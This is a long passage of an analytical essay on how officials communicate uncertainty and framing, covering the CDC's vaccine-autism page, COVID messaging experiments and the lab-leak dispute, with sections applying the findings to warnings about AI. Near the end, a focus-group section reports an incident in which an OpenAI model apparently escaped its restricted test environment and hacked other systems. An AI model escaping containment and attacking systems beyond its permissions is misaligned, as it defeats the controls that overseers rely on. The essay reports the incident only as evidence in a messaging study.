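Openness also made people less likely to accept the original advice against cleaning phones, lowering the odds of a higher rating for it by 37%. In this case the advice turned out to be wrong, so it was better that fewer people accept it. Mendoza and D’Agostino McGowan apply this to masks, which only 12% of Americans in one survey said they wore in mid-March 2020. They suggest that the other 88% might have complied better when the advice changed in April if officials had admitted how weak the evidence against masks was. This is a reasonable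 guess, but phones involved no shortage and no party politics. Some Americans who heard in March that the evidence against masks was weak would also have bought the masks that hospitals needed.

### "Not ruled out"

In all of these experiments, the doubt that officials expressed was at least plausible. *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines* (Böhm, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tested an official statement of doubt on a question that researchers had largely settled. For years CDC's website had said there was no link between vaccines and autism. In November 2025 the agency rewrote the page at the behest of Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime opponent of vaccines. According to Nautilus' *Vaccine Hesitancy in an Era of Misinformation* (2026), the agency now said that "vaccines do not cause autism" was "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that studies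 had "not ruled out the possibility" that infant vaccines cause it.

Böhm and colleagues showed 2,989 American adults the old text, the new text or neither. People who read the new text thought side effects were more likely, felt less sure that vaccines were safe, were less willing to get vaccinated, and trusted the CDC less. According to the University of Vienna's *Communication from the US health authority CDC fuels scepticism about vaccines*, they were also more willing to endorse tactics typical of science denial, such as quoting studies selectively or demanding impossible standards of proof. *Words matter*, from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, adds that the effect was similar regardless of which party people supported.

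Many Americans were already unsure whether vaccines cause autism when the CDC changed its website. The health research organization KFF reports in *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public’s Uncertainty* (2025) that 63% of adults had heard the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is a proven cause of autism. Few firmly believed it, but most were not sure it was false.

This result differs from that of Batteux and colleagues, whose hedging official lost nothing by admitting doubt, partly because the two cases differ in what the doubt was about and how well the words matched the evidence. Officials report real uncertainty when they accurately tell people how much the research leaves unknown, but they manufacture uncertainty when they choose words that make a question seem more open than the research leaves it. Manufactured doubt is hard to call a lie because each sentence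 in it may be true.

The phrase "not ruled out" is useful for manufacturing doubt because it remains true however much evidence accumulates. Suppose researchers look for a side effect that has no other cause and find no cases. If they followed 1,000 children, the data are still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 in 1,000, by the usual 95% standard. If they followed a million, the limit is about 3 in a million. Neither result rules out the side effect, because no study of any size could show that the rate is exactly zero. An official who reports real uncertainty gives the limit, which falls as the evidence grows, instead of saying only "not ruled out".

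Researchers had looked hard for a link between vaccines and autism, so their failure to find one should have been very reassuring, but CDC told the public to discount it. Many people made the opposite mistake in January 2020, when they took comfort from the lack of clear evidence that COVID-19 spread between humans, although the search for that evidence had barely begun.

Böhm and colleagues do not object to being open about uncertainty. In the University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026), their co-author Lau Lilleholt Harpviken complains of doubt "out of proportion to the evidence". Böhm wants officials who mention uncertainty to describe the overall state of the research and make a clear recommendation. The official who expressed uncertainty in the experiment by Batteux and colleagues came close to this by explaining that the data were limited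 and calling the vaccine the best available option.

The new CDC text in the experiment expressed doubt, but it also included the accusation that "studies supporting a link have been ignored by health authorities". Anyone who believed this accusation had a separate reason to distrust CDC, so the experiment can't show that uncertainty caused the whole fall in trust.

The other weakness is that the experiment did not test whether people can tell real doubt from manufactured doubt. Participants might have reacted the same way if the doubt had been justified, and their reluctance would then have been sensible. Research on vaccines and autism, not participants' responses, shows that this doubt was manufactured. To find out whether listeners can tell the difference, researchers would have to show everyone the same expression of doubt and vary the evidence behind it. Until someone shows that they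 can, it is safer to assume that most people depend on the speaker to express only as much doubt as the evidence warrants. A reputation for candour is then also useful to someone who wants to spread false doubt.

### Why the results conflict

These experiments disagree partly because they stop at different points. A confident message does better than an uncertain one at first, but worse after something goes wrong. Researchers who measure reactions to a single message will tend to find the disadvantages of admitting uncertainty and miss the benefits. Batteux and colleagues and Stedtnitz and colleagues added a second stage, but both used it to deliver bad news. If later research had confirmed the 60% figure, the confident official might have done better. Neither experiment can show whether hedging helps on average, because that depends on how often official estimates turn out to be too optimistic.

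Whether openness looks like a success also depends on what researchers measure. Petersen and colleagues found that the same text raised trust and lowered vaccine acceptance. People who run vaccination campaigns will naturally look at acceptance first, but someone responsible for an agency's standing over decades should give more weight to trust.

Wording explains several of the remaining conflicts. In a study before COVID-19, researchers told people about a vaccine for an imaginary pandemic and said "we are not sure exactly how effective it will be". Batteux and colleagues note that this lowered both trust and willingness to be vaccinated, while the range of 50% to 70% in their own study did not. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar result from five experiments on other topics.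 Stating uncertainty lowered trust only a little, and mostly when it was put in words rather than as a range of numbers. A range shows people how bad things could get, which they would otherwise have to imagine.

In another COVID-19 experiment, by Kelp and colleagues, participants who read an uncertain text became less willing to take the vaccine, which seems to conflict with these results. But Stedtnitz and colleagues point out that the text with little uncertainty also described the vaccine as "100% effective" against severe disease, while the uncertain text gave no numbers. Participants may have preferred the vaccine that sounded more effective.

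The audience's existing opinions also have a fairly consistent effect. In both the Cambridge experiments and the mobile phone experiment, openness worked best on people who did not already agree with the speaker. The German survey fits this pattern, since critics of the restrictions were the group most in favor of a report that was open about uncertainty. Communicators whose audience already agrees with them gain the least from admitting doubts, and may lose a little.

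### What carries over to warnings about AI

These experiments mostly concerned vaccines and simple precautions, for which officials could take a range from trial data. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at between 5% and 30% has no trial to cite, and other experts will give figures far outside that range. The reviews that Stedtnitz and colleagues draw on found that people react worst to uncertainty caused by disagreement among experts, and least badly to uncertainty caused by technical limits on the data. So a warning about AI may lose more trust by admitting uncertainty than a vaccine announcement did. Hiding the disagreement would do little to help, because the experts who disagree also give interviews.

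There is some evidence on forecasts of rare disasters. Batteux and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants learned that terrorists had carried out an attack and then saw what intelligence analysts had forecast. Participants found the analysts more credible, and blamed them less, if the forecasts had expressed uncertainty. But in a similar study of volcanoes and other geological hazards, stating uncertainty made no detectable difference to credibility after an unlikely event. Both studies tested reactions to forecasts of events that had happened. People who warn about AI more often have to explain why a year has passed without a catastrophe, and the experiments on vaccines do not cover that either.

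Both sides of the argument about AI can use the phrase "not ruled out", since nobody has ruled out that advanced AI will kill everyone or that it will be harmless. Both statements were true in 2015 and would remain true after a great deal of new evidence. A warning is more informative, though also more open to criticism, if it includes a probability, the basis for that probability, and what would raise or lower it.

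Forewarning people that advice may change looks easier to apply to AI. AI systems change within months, so recommendations about which safeguards are good enough will probably change too, and Gretton and colleagues found that forewarning helped when advice changed. But their experiments covered only advice that stayed the same or became more cautious. People who predict a catastrophe by a certain date may instead have to announce that the danger is smaller or further off than they said. Gretton and colleagues think the public might forgive that more readily, since it is natural to start out careful, but they did not test it. The officials who had to scale down their warnings about swine flu in 2009 got little credit for it.

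## Experiments on protecting yourself versus protecting others

A large group of experiments varied whom an official asked people to protect. A self-protective framing is an appeal to protect oneself, such as "wear a mask so that you don't catch the virus", and a prosocial framing is an appeal to protect others, such as "wear a mask so that you don't give it to your neighbours". The same mask can do both, so an official can usually choose either framing without misleading anyone.

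In surveys of Americans in March 2020, appeals to protect others worked slightly better than appeals to protect yourself. That advantage had disappeared by late April, and studies that measured behavior rather than stated intentions mostly found that neither appeal made much difference. People who warn about AI have a further problem, because most of their listeners have no simple precaution comparable to wearing a mask.

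### "Don't get it" or "don't spread it"

Jordan, Yoeli and Rand (2021) ran the first two experiments in *Don't get it or don't spread it* on 14 and 16 March 2020, when the United States had fewer than 2,000 confirmed cases. Everyone who received a message read the same basic facts about the virus. One group then read that it was "a serious threat to you" and that they could keep themselves safe. A second group read that it was "a serious threat to your community" and that they could keep their community safe, and a third group read both. Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how strongly they intended to take precautions such as washing their hands more and staying at home.

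Between 17 and 30 April, the researchers repeated the comparison with 3,985 people, this time measuring intentions before and after the message. In December they ran it with subscribers to the newsletter of COVID Act Now, a website that tracked the pandemic. The newsletter urged readers to download a contact-tracing app, and the researchers counted how many of those who opened the email clicked the link.

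| 2020 | Measure | Protect yourself | Protect others | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 March | Average intention, out of 100 | 79.9 | 82.5 | 81.1 |
| 17–30 April | Rise in average intention | 3.6 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| 21–23 December | Share who clicked | 6.3% | 6.6% | 7.3% |

In March, the prosocial message had a real but small advantage over the self-protective one (d = 0.16). This was less than half the effect on trust that Batteux and colleagues found for giving a range. The advantage did not appear on a more detailed list of places to avoid, such as bars, restaurants and gyms. In April, all three messages raised intentions by about the same amount.

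Jordan and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data why the change occurred. In mid-March a healthy American could reasonably have thought the virus mainly endangered other people, which was harder to believe by late April. But the researchers had also rewritten the messages and the list of precautions, which now included wearing masks and letting the government track one's movements. So the April result does not show that the original message had stopped working.

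The December experiment is the only one of the three that recorded what people did, but it has the weakest design. COVID Act Now divided its subscribers by surname and sent each group a different version of the message on a different day, with different news below it. The combined message got about one more click per hundred readers than the self-protective one, but the difference could also be due to more interesting news in that day's newsletter.

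Two experiments in Japan gave similar results. *Self-Interested Framed and Prosocially Framed Messaging Can Equally Promote COVID-19 Prevention Intention* (Miyajima and Murakami, 2021) repeated the comparison and found no difference. *Effective but fragile?* (Sasaki, Kurokawa and Ohtake, 2021) surveyed participants four times between April and August 2020, showing them the same message repeatedly. Some read that by avoiding contact they could "protect the lives of people close to you", and others that they could protect their own. Appeals to protect others did at least as well as the self-protective one. But the messages improved people's stated intentions more than their later reported behavior, and on some measures people who had read a message reported worse behavior.

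Jordan and colleagues also found that people who thought the virus threatened their community intended to take more precautions, and that this link was much stronger than the link with fear for themselves. But none of the messages changed how threatened people felt, either for themselves or for others, so the finding doesn't show that officials should talk about the community. Concern for others may have motivated many people in March 2020, but a paragraph and a flier may not have been able to increase it.

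### People who did not want the vaccine

For vaccines, the self-protective appeal worked better, though only with one group. Freeman, Loe and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 18,855 British adults to read one of ten texts in January and February 2021 (*Effects of different types of written vaccination information on COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy*). The shortest text said only that the vaccines were safe and effective. The others added information on the benefits to the reader, the benefits to everyone else, the seriousness of the disease, or how quickly scientists had developed the vaccines.

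None of the additions changed the minds of people who were already willing to be vaccinated or merely doubtful. The text on personal benefits did reduce hesitancy among the strongly hesitant, who said they would put off vaccination for as long as possible or never get it. On a scale of hesitancy from 7 to 35, they averaged 28.5 after the shortest text and 27.0 after the text on personal benefits. Their average was only about half a point lower after the texts on collective benefits than after the shortest text, a difference that could have been due to chance.

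A fall of 1.5 points is a useful effect for one short text, but it did not make the strongly hesitant willing to get vaccinated. After reading the most effective text, they were still far more hesitant than the doubtful group, which averaged about 20.5.

Adding the collective benefits to the personal ones made the text less effective, lowering hesitancy by only 0.4 points. This suggests that adding a reason people don't care about can weaken one they do care about. But that may not always happen, because a longer text that combined both kinds of benefit with information on the seriousness of the disease and the safety of the vaccines lowered hesitancy by 0.9 points. Among people who had not yet had a vaccine, two of the collective-benefit texts also had a detectable effect, though a smaller one than the personal-benefit text.

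An earlier survey by the same Oxford group found that awareness of the collective benefit was the belief most closely tied to accepting a vaccine. Yet telling strongly hesitant people about that benefit did little, and it was not the most useful belief to put in a message to them.

### Moral reasons and plain reminders

Officials can give people different moral reasons to protect others. Everett and Colombatta (2020), in *The effectiveness of moral messages on public health behavioral intentions*, gave 1,032 Americans a message in favour of social distancing that appealed to duty, to being a good person, to the consequences for everyone, or to no moral reason. The message came from either a leader or an ordinary citizen. The appeal to duty had modest effects on some intentions. *The Behavioral Impact of Moral Appeals* (2026), a meta-analysis, describes the evidence as mixed on whether moral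 appeals change behaviour.

One reason for doubt is that many experiments compare a message with no message. Reading anything about a virus may make people more careful, whatever the message says about duty or neighbours. In *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*, Pink, Stagnaro and Chu (2023) dealt with this by adding a message that only reminded people of the virus and the recommended precautions. They started with 56 short messages, 31 from social science research and 25 from members of the public, and tested the four that people rated most persuasive. The preprint, *Short messages encouraging compliance with COVID-19 public health guidelines*, reports that these four raised intentions to comply compared with no message, but none consistently beat the reminder.

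The same doubt applies to the first March experiment by Jordan and colleagues, in which the prosocial message beat no message by 5.5 points. Some of that gain probably came from the facts about the virus that all the messages included. The gap between the prosocial and self-protective messages, which was about half as large, is a better estimate of the framing's effect.

### What survived in the field

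In April 2020, 42 academics published a widely read article on how behavioural science could help in the pandemic, and many governments drew on it. Ruggeri, Stock and colleagues (2023) later evaluated its advice in *A synthesis of evidence for policy from behavioural science during COVID-19*. Two teams, one independent of the original article, checked 19 of its claims against 747 papers. They found evidence on 18 claims and judged that it supported 16.

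The two claims that failed were that messages tend to persuade people when they stress benefits to the recipient, and that they tend to do so when they stress protecting others. Some online experiments had found small positive effects, but the reviewers found that neither appeal had a measurable effect on behaviour in real-world studies. They judged that matching a message to the listener's moral values had a small effect, though nobody had tested this in the field. Appeals to social consensus also had small effects online, but a field study did not reproduce them.

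Using speakers an audience already trusts, such as local or religious leaders, worked better. The reviewers rated the effect as medium, and field studies had replicated it. Making vaccines easier to get also reduced hesitancy.

The reviewers based these ratings on their own judgment and did not calculate an average effect. Some of the original authors also helped grade their own claims. They had a reason to be lenient, which makes the two failures more believable. Ruggeri and colleagues suggest that the two appeals may have shown no effect because each works on different people. An appeal that helps with one group and does nothing for a larger one will look ineffective on average, as the personal-benefit text did in the British trial.

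### Why the results differ

Staying at home and getting vaccinated protect different people. Suppose a healthy 25-year-old has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying if infected, and would pass the virus to two people whose average risk is 1 in 200. Avoiding infection prevents 0.0001 expected deaths for the 25-year-old and 0.01 among the other two, a hundred times as many. For an 80-year-old whose own risk is 1 in 12, the personal benefit is about eight times the benefit to the other two. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why "protect others" was a natural message for young adults in March 2020. The online samples that Jordan and colleagues used were younger than the country as a whole.

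A vaccine's benefit to others depends on how well it stops people from passing on the virus, which was less certain in early 2021 than how well it protected the person who took it. Any side effects also fall on that person alone. Freeman and colleagues argue that people preoccupied with the risk to their own bodies decide in personal terms, so a personal benefit is the natural thing to weigh against that risk. This is plausible, but they tested whether the text worked by changing people's beliefs about the vaccine and found no sign that it did.

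Ceylan and Hayran (2021), in *Message Framing Effects on Individuals' Social Distancing and Helping Behavior*, found that prosocial messages worked better at encouraging distancing among people who had little fear of the virus and little sense of control over events. Ceylan and Hayran think such messages work by making people feel jointly responsible.

In a field experiment that Jordan and colleagues review, Facebook advertisements saying "protect your community" drew fewer clicks than those saying "protect yourself", but "protect your loved ones" did as well as "protect yourself". How close people feel to the person in danger may affect their response more than whether the message is selfish or generous.

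### When the listener has no mask to wear

Every action requested in these messages would reduce a danger directly. A mask gives its wearer some protection even if nobody else wears one. But private citizens can do very little at home to reduce the risk that an AI system escapes human control. Mostly, they can support a policy by voting, writing to a legislator, giving money or answering a pollster.

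Suppose a letter raises the chance that a safety law passes by one in a million, and the law would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by one percentage point. The letter lowers its writer's own risk of death by only 1 in 100 million, but across eight billion people it saves 80 lives in expectation. By this calculation, an appeal to protect everyone gives people a very good reason to write, while an appeal to protect themselves gives them almost none. People may not find this argument persuasive, though, since "everyone" is about as distant a group as an advertisement could name.

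Policy support is also a poor outcome to measure, because expressing it takes little effort and many people already do. *The AI Safety Majority*, a poll of 1,007 likely American voters by the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found that support for oversight ranged from 59% to 78% depending on how the question was framed. Far fewer people treat AI as a priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues, and only about 2% did both. "Don't care" is a harsh description of those who thought extinction likely but didn't prioritise AI, since people may care a good deal about a danger and still rank it below one they think their vote can affect.

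The closest test of whether it matters who is at stake, when the audience can only support a policy or give money, comes from climate change. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,654 parents read either a letter written as if by their own child in the future, a letter from an unrelated future person, or a factual report. Compared with the report, neither letter clearly increased support for climate policies or donations to a reforestation charity, and the two letters did about equally well. If a letter from their own child made no clear difference to parents, replacing "you" with "your community" in a leaflet about AI probably won't either.

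*The As-If Machine* (2026) reports better results from a more demanding exercise, in which people worked with an AI system to imagine how a distant policy problem might affect their own lives. Compared with reading a ready-made story, the exercise shifted attitudes on protecting satellites from hackers by 0.54 standard deviations, but attitudes on science funding by only 0.16. In one of the experiments, many participants wrote that they had discovered how much they relied on things they had never noticed. People may find it easier to see how they rely on satellites, which phone maps use, than on research budgets. However, the exercise changed policy attitudes less reliably than it made the risks feel close.

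### Message tests on AI

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The messages covered six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Participants repeatedly saw four messages at a time and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs ranked first and those about existential risk ranked last. Messages about children also did well, ranking second even among people who were not parents.

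The ranking fits the Facebook result, since people's jobs and children are close to them and humanity is not. But the messages also differed in the kind of harm they described and how familiar it was, so the test does not isolate the effect of who is at stake. It also cannot show whether any message would move people to act, because participants had to choose between messages. Pink and colleagues also chose messages that people had rated as persuasive, and those did no better than a reminder. Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for advocacy groups and a campaign agency, found in focus groups that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political action, and tended to think that retraining was their own responsibility. A self-protective message about AI can therefore worry people but lead them to retrain instead of taking political action.

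In a second test, in July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played messages to focus groups of conservatives and liberals, who turned a dial as they listened. According to its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the claim that AI is making people dumber got a poor response because users did not think it was making *them* dumber, though they worried about what it was doing to children. Participants backed six specific policies, including a "kill switch" for emergencies, whether or not they feared a catastrophe.

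Catastrophe seemed plausible to them because of a real incident, in which an OpenAI model had escaped its restricted test environment and hacked others. In the first round of groups, warnings from the heads of AI companies had persuaded liberals fairly well but not conservatives. When the firm replaced those warnings with the incident, the script became much more persuasive. The groups were small and had no control, and the firm had also changed other parts of the script. Still, the result suggests that campaigners may gain more from evidence that the danger is real than from a better choice of whom to present as the victim.

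Some audiences, such as legislators, can act on a warning about extinction by proposing laws. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues against opening with extinction when addressing the public, but notes that a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI used that opening to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back safety measures publicly. The essay also cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi on 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, in which reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms. Campaigners can therefore talk to the public about jobs and children and to legislators about extinction, as long as they would be comfortable with each audience hearing what they told the other.

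## The laboratory-leak hypothesis and its early dismissal

In early 2020, several leading scientists claimed more certainty about the origin of the virus than they had. CDC did the opposite in 2025, when it rewrote its page on vaccines and autism to express more doubt than the research supported. The scientists' overstatement doesn't settle where the virus came from, because a conclusion can be true even when people overstate the evidence for it.

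There are two main hypotheses about the origin of the virus. One is that an infected animal passed it to people, probably through the wildlife trade. Many of the first known patients had links to the Huanan market in Wuhan, where traders sold live wild animals. The other hypothesis is that the virus escaped during research, either in its natural form or after scientists had altered it. Suspicion has fallen mainly on the Wuhan Institute of Virology, whose scientists collected bat coronaviruses and experimented on them.

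### The Lancet statement

On 19 February 2020, 27 scientists from nine countries published a statement in The Lancet, a medical journal, supporting their Chinese colleagues. They condemned "conspiracy theories suggesting that COVID-19 does not have a natural origin", wrote that they spoke "in one voice", and declared no competing interests. ChemDiv's *Scientists ‘strongly condemn’ rumors and conspiracy theories about origin of coronavirus outbreak* notes that they did not say which theories they meant. An online petition, *Support for the public health professionals of China combatting COVID-19* (2020), invited the public to sign so that "unfounded rumors may be quashed", and 20,347 people did.

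Peter Daszak, who drafted the statement, was president of EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit. It had worked with the Wuhan institute since 2004, according to Inference's *Thunder out of China*, and had passed on part of a US government grant to the institute. US Right to Know (2021), a campaign group, published the 6 February email circulating the draft, which said that rumours were targeting scientists "with whom we’ve collaborated for many years". In another email that day, Daszak told Ralph Baric, an American coronavirus researcher who had also worked with the institute, that neither of them should sign, to give the statement some distance from them. Baric did not sign, but Daszak did. The Lancet published a fuller account of Daszak's interests in June 2021, 16 months after the statement.

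Daszak's ties do not show that he was wrong. Most outsiders who knew the institute's work had collaborated with it, and he may sincerely have been defending colleagues he thought innocent. But readers needed to know about the ties to judge how much weight to give the statement, and the emails show that he had thought about how those ties would look. Evidence from AI researchers with a stake in an AI company is likewise useful, provided they disclose the stake.

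### What a genome can show

A month later, Kristian Andersen, a virologist at Scripps Research in California, and four colleagues set out the scientific case in the journal *Nature Medicine*. *The proximal origin of SARS-CoV-2* (Andersen, Rambaut and colleagues, 2020) examined the virus's genome for signs of engineering, concentrating on the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells.

The spike binds tightly to human cells, although computer models had predicted that its binding region would not work especially well. Someone designing a virus would probably have copied a solution already known to work, so Andersen and colleagues inferred that natural selection had found this one. Viruses from pangolins had a nearly identical binding region, which showed that it could evolve in nature. The spike also has a furin cleavage site, a short stretch that human enzymes can cut and that helps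 the virus infect cells. None of the virus's close known relatives had one, but some more distant coronaviruses did. The genome also did not match any virus that laboratories were known to use as a starting point for engineering.

This is good evidence against a virus someone designed from published parts. It is much weaker evidence against an accident, because a virus that a researcher brings back from a cave has the same genome as one that reaches a market in an animal. Andersen and colleagues partly recognized this when they wrote that it was currently impossible to prove or disprove the other theories they had discussed. But in the next sentence they said they did not believe "any type of laboratory-based scenario is plausible".

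The second sentence was the one people remembered. By 14 April, the paper had received 3.77 million visits on the journal's website, but other researchers had cited it only five times.

### Private doubts

The group was less certain in its private messages, which congressional investigators began releasing in 2023. In early February 2020 Andersen called a laboratory escape "friggin' likely" and wrote that it was "not some fringe theory". His co-author Andrew Rambaut worried about the uproar if anyone serious accused China of even an accidental release. He suggested saying that they could not distinguish natural evolution from an escape and were therefore content to ascribe the virus to natural processes. Part of his reasoning was strategic, because it concerned how people would react to an accusation and not where the virus came from.

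Andersen's defence is that he began with doubts, examined them and resolved them before publication, as scientists are supposed to do. The timing partly supports him, because the pangolin sequences became available in February, after his most alarmed messages, and removed one of his reasons for suspecting that the virus was engineered. But the sequences had little bearing on whether a natural virus had escaped from a laboratory by accident.

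Mahncke (2026), in *Fauci Toadies Privately Called Lab Leak Theory ‘Highly Likely’*, argues that a newer release of 1,123 pages refutes this defence. He quotes Andersen writing in June 2020 of "some smoking(ish) guns starting to appear that I'm not comfortable with". Mahncke was writing for The Federalist, a conservative magazine, and one line from 1,123 pages is a small sample. Doubts in June also do not prove that Andersen had doubts in March. But if his June doubts were serious, he should have told the public, which had read his paper as settling the question.

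Critics also allege that Anthony Fauci, whose institute funded both Andersen and, through EcoHealth, work in Wuhan, was behind the paper. Fauci joined a conference call about the virus's origin on 1 February, and Andersen later told a journal that Fauci and two other science officials had "prompted" the group's work. That does not show that Fauci dictated its conclusion. The DisInformation Chronicle, a newsletter hostile to Andersen, also reports an allegation that a federal grant to Andersen's team was a bribe. Andersen told Congress under oath that his team had applied for the grant in June 2019 and that independent experts had scored the application that November, before anyone knew of the virus. The agency did not finalize the grant until 21 May 2020. That delay is a reason to have disclosed the pending application, but it is very weak evidence of a bribe.

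The dispute continues. On 18 November 2026, Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health, asked *Nature Medicine* to investigate alleged ghostwriting and consider retracting the paper. Bhattacharya co-wrote the Great Barrington Declaration, which Fauci's colleagues had tried to discredit in 2020. Sanders (2026), in *The NIH's bluff must be called over its ghostwriting probe demand*, replies that Bhattacharya offered no evidence and that the journal should refuse.

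### From "debunked" to an open question

On 16 February 2020 Tom Cotton, a Republican senator, said on television that he had no evidence that the disease had come from the Wuhan laboratory, but that people needed to ask whether it had. In a headline, The Washington Post called the idea a "conspiracy theory" that was "already debunked". More than a year later the newspaper withdrew both terms, explaining that nobody had determined the disease's origin then or since.

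Many journalists took the same position as the Post. In *Origins of SARS-CoV-2*, Metzl, who considers both a natural and a laboratory origin possible, complains that people treated any mention of a laboratory as irresponsible or even racist. The concern about racism was reasonable because people of Asian descent were facing abuse over the virus. It was a good reason to choose words carefully, but it had no bearing on whether there had been an accident.

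On 8 February 2021, Facebook turned the apparent consensus into a rule by adding the claim that COVID-19 was man-made or manufactured to the list of false claims it would remove. According to the Associated Press (2021), the same list covered claims that vaccines were ineffective or toxic. Researchers could answer the vaccine claims with large trials, but they had no comparable evidence on the virus's origin. Read literally, the rule did not cover the claim that a natural virus had escaped from a laboratory, but few users could have been sure of that.

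The day after Facebook's announcement, a joint team from WHO and China, which included Daszak, called a laboratory incident "extremely unlikely". At the end of March, WHO's director-general said that the team had not examined the possibility thoroughly enough. On 14 May, the journal Science published a letter from Jesse Bloom, a virologist, and 17 other scientists. They wrote that an accidental release and a natural spillover both remained "viable", and called for a proper investigation. The signatories included Baric and Michael Worobey, an evolutionary biologist who later led one of the main studies supporting a market origin.

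On 26 May President Biden disclosed that he had ordered the intelligence agencies to report on the origin within 90 days. Facebook dropped its rule the same day, citing "ongoing investigations" in *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (Rosen, 2020), a post the company kept revising. The evidence had changed little in the 15 weeks the rule had lasted, but respected scientists were now saying publicly that the question was open.

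### Why 80% does not make the alternative implausible

Suppose a virologist in March 2020 thought there was an 80% chance that the virus had a natural origin. The virologist could honestly call a natural origin likely, but could not honestly call the alternative implausible, because people do not usually use that word for a 20% chance.

To go from 80% to 99% confidence in a natural origin, the virologist would need new evidence that was about 25 times as probable if the origin was natural as if it was not. That would raise the odds from 4:1 to 99:1.

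The 80% figure is close to experts' later estimates. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute published a survey of 168 virologists and other specialists in 2024, in which the average respondent gave a natural origin a 77% chance and a research accident 21%. Like Andersen, most thought the market or a similar origin more likely, but on average they did not consider a research accident implausible.

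The laboratory-leak hypothesis was easier to dismiss because several claims were treated as one. "It came from a laboratory" could mean that China had built a weapon, that researchers had altered a virus in an experiment, or that someone had caught an unaltered virus at work. The first was far-fetched. The third required no malice, and laboratory workers had already caught SARS in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004. *Global health experts condemn virus conspiracy against Chinese scientists*, an article in the state-owned China Daily, presented the Lancet statement as the answer to a rumour about a biological weapon. The statement's wording allowed this because it condemned every alternative to a natural origin without naming any.

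Suppose the virologist's remaining 20% consists of 1% for a weapon, 4% for an altered virus that was not a weapon and 15% for the escape of an unaltered virus. Proof that there was no weapon would lower the chance of a laboratory origin only to 19/99, or about 19%. Proof that nobody had altered the virus would still leave a chance of 15/95, or about 16%. Completely refuting the weapon story would therefore provide almost no evidence about whether there had been an accident.

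People also confuse different claims about AI. A critic who explains that computers do not hate anyone has answered films about vengeful robots, but not the worry that a capable system might pursue a badly chosen goal. People who warn about AI can make this mistake too, for example by citing proof that criminals misuse AI as evidence that it will escape human control.

### Where the origin question stands

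The scientific case for a natural origin is stronger than it was in 2020. SARS had reached people through traded animals, and two studies in Science in 2022 pointed to the Huanan market. Worobey and colleagues mapped the homes of 155 people who fell ill in December 2019 and found that they clustered around the market, even for patients with no known link to it. Positive swabs from the market were concentrated where traders had sold live mammals. Pekar and colleagues argued that two early branches of the virus came from at least two separate jumps from animals, which would be hard to explain with a single laboratory accident. In 2024 another team reported genetic material from raccoon dogs, which can catch the virus, in swabs from a stall where the virus was also present. Nobody has publicly shown that the Wuhan institute had the virus, or a close enough ancestor, before the outbreak.

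The main gap is that nobody has found an infected animal. The authorities closed the market on 1 January 2020, and traders' live animals were gone before anyone could test them. Critics add that doctors looked for early cases near the market and so were bound to find them there. Weissman (2026) argues that correcting coding and logic errors in the paper by Pekar and colleagues reverses its result, and that this also weakens the study by Worobey and colleagues. Without the two jumps from animals to people, the market would still be a possible source, but a laboratory accident would fit the data more easily.

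Andersen, who worked on both 2022 studies, called them the strongest evidence to date for a market origin. MDedge quotes him as saying that they had not disproved a laboratory leak, that nobody ever would, and that the market was "more plausible". His claim was more modest than the one he made in March 2020, even though he now had better evidence.

Intelligence agencies disagree about whether COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory. American agencies use "confidence" to describe the quality of their evidence rather than the probability of their conclusion. An agency can therefore think a leak more likely than not but have low confidence in that judgment because its evidence is thin.

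| Body | Origin it favours | Stated confidence or probability |
|---|---|---|
| US National Intelligence Council and four agencies (2023) | Natural | Low confidence |
| FBI (2023) | Laboratory | Moderate confidence |
| US Department of Energy (2023) | Laboratory | Low confidence |
| CIA (January 2025) | Laboratory | Low confidence |
| German foreign intelligence service (2020) | Laboratory | 80–95% probability |

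The German government kept its intelligence service's estimate secret until newspapers revealed it in March 2025. In June 2025, WHO's scientific advisory group on the origins of new diseases concluded that the weight of the available evidence suggested a natural spillover. But the group could neither investigate nor exclude a laboratory accident, because China had not shared early genetic sequences, details of the animals on sale or records of the laboratories' work. WHO's director-general said that all hypotheses still had to be considered.

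The Trump administration has since claimed more certainty than its own agencies have reported. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025), subtitled "The True Origins of Covid-19", gives five arguments. One is that the virus has a feature "not found in nature", apparently the furin cleavage site, which other coronaviruses do have. Another is that a natural source would have surfaced by now. But even the Rational Optimist Society's *The evidence suggests Covid-19 came from a lab*, which calls the case for a leak strong though circumstantial, concedes that the source of Ebola has also been difficult to trace. A better argument is that Wuhan has China's leading laboratory for such viruses, which did risky work with inadequate precautions. This is a good reason to take the possibility of an accident seriously, but it doesn't prove that one happened.

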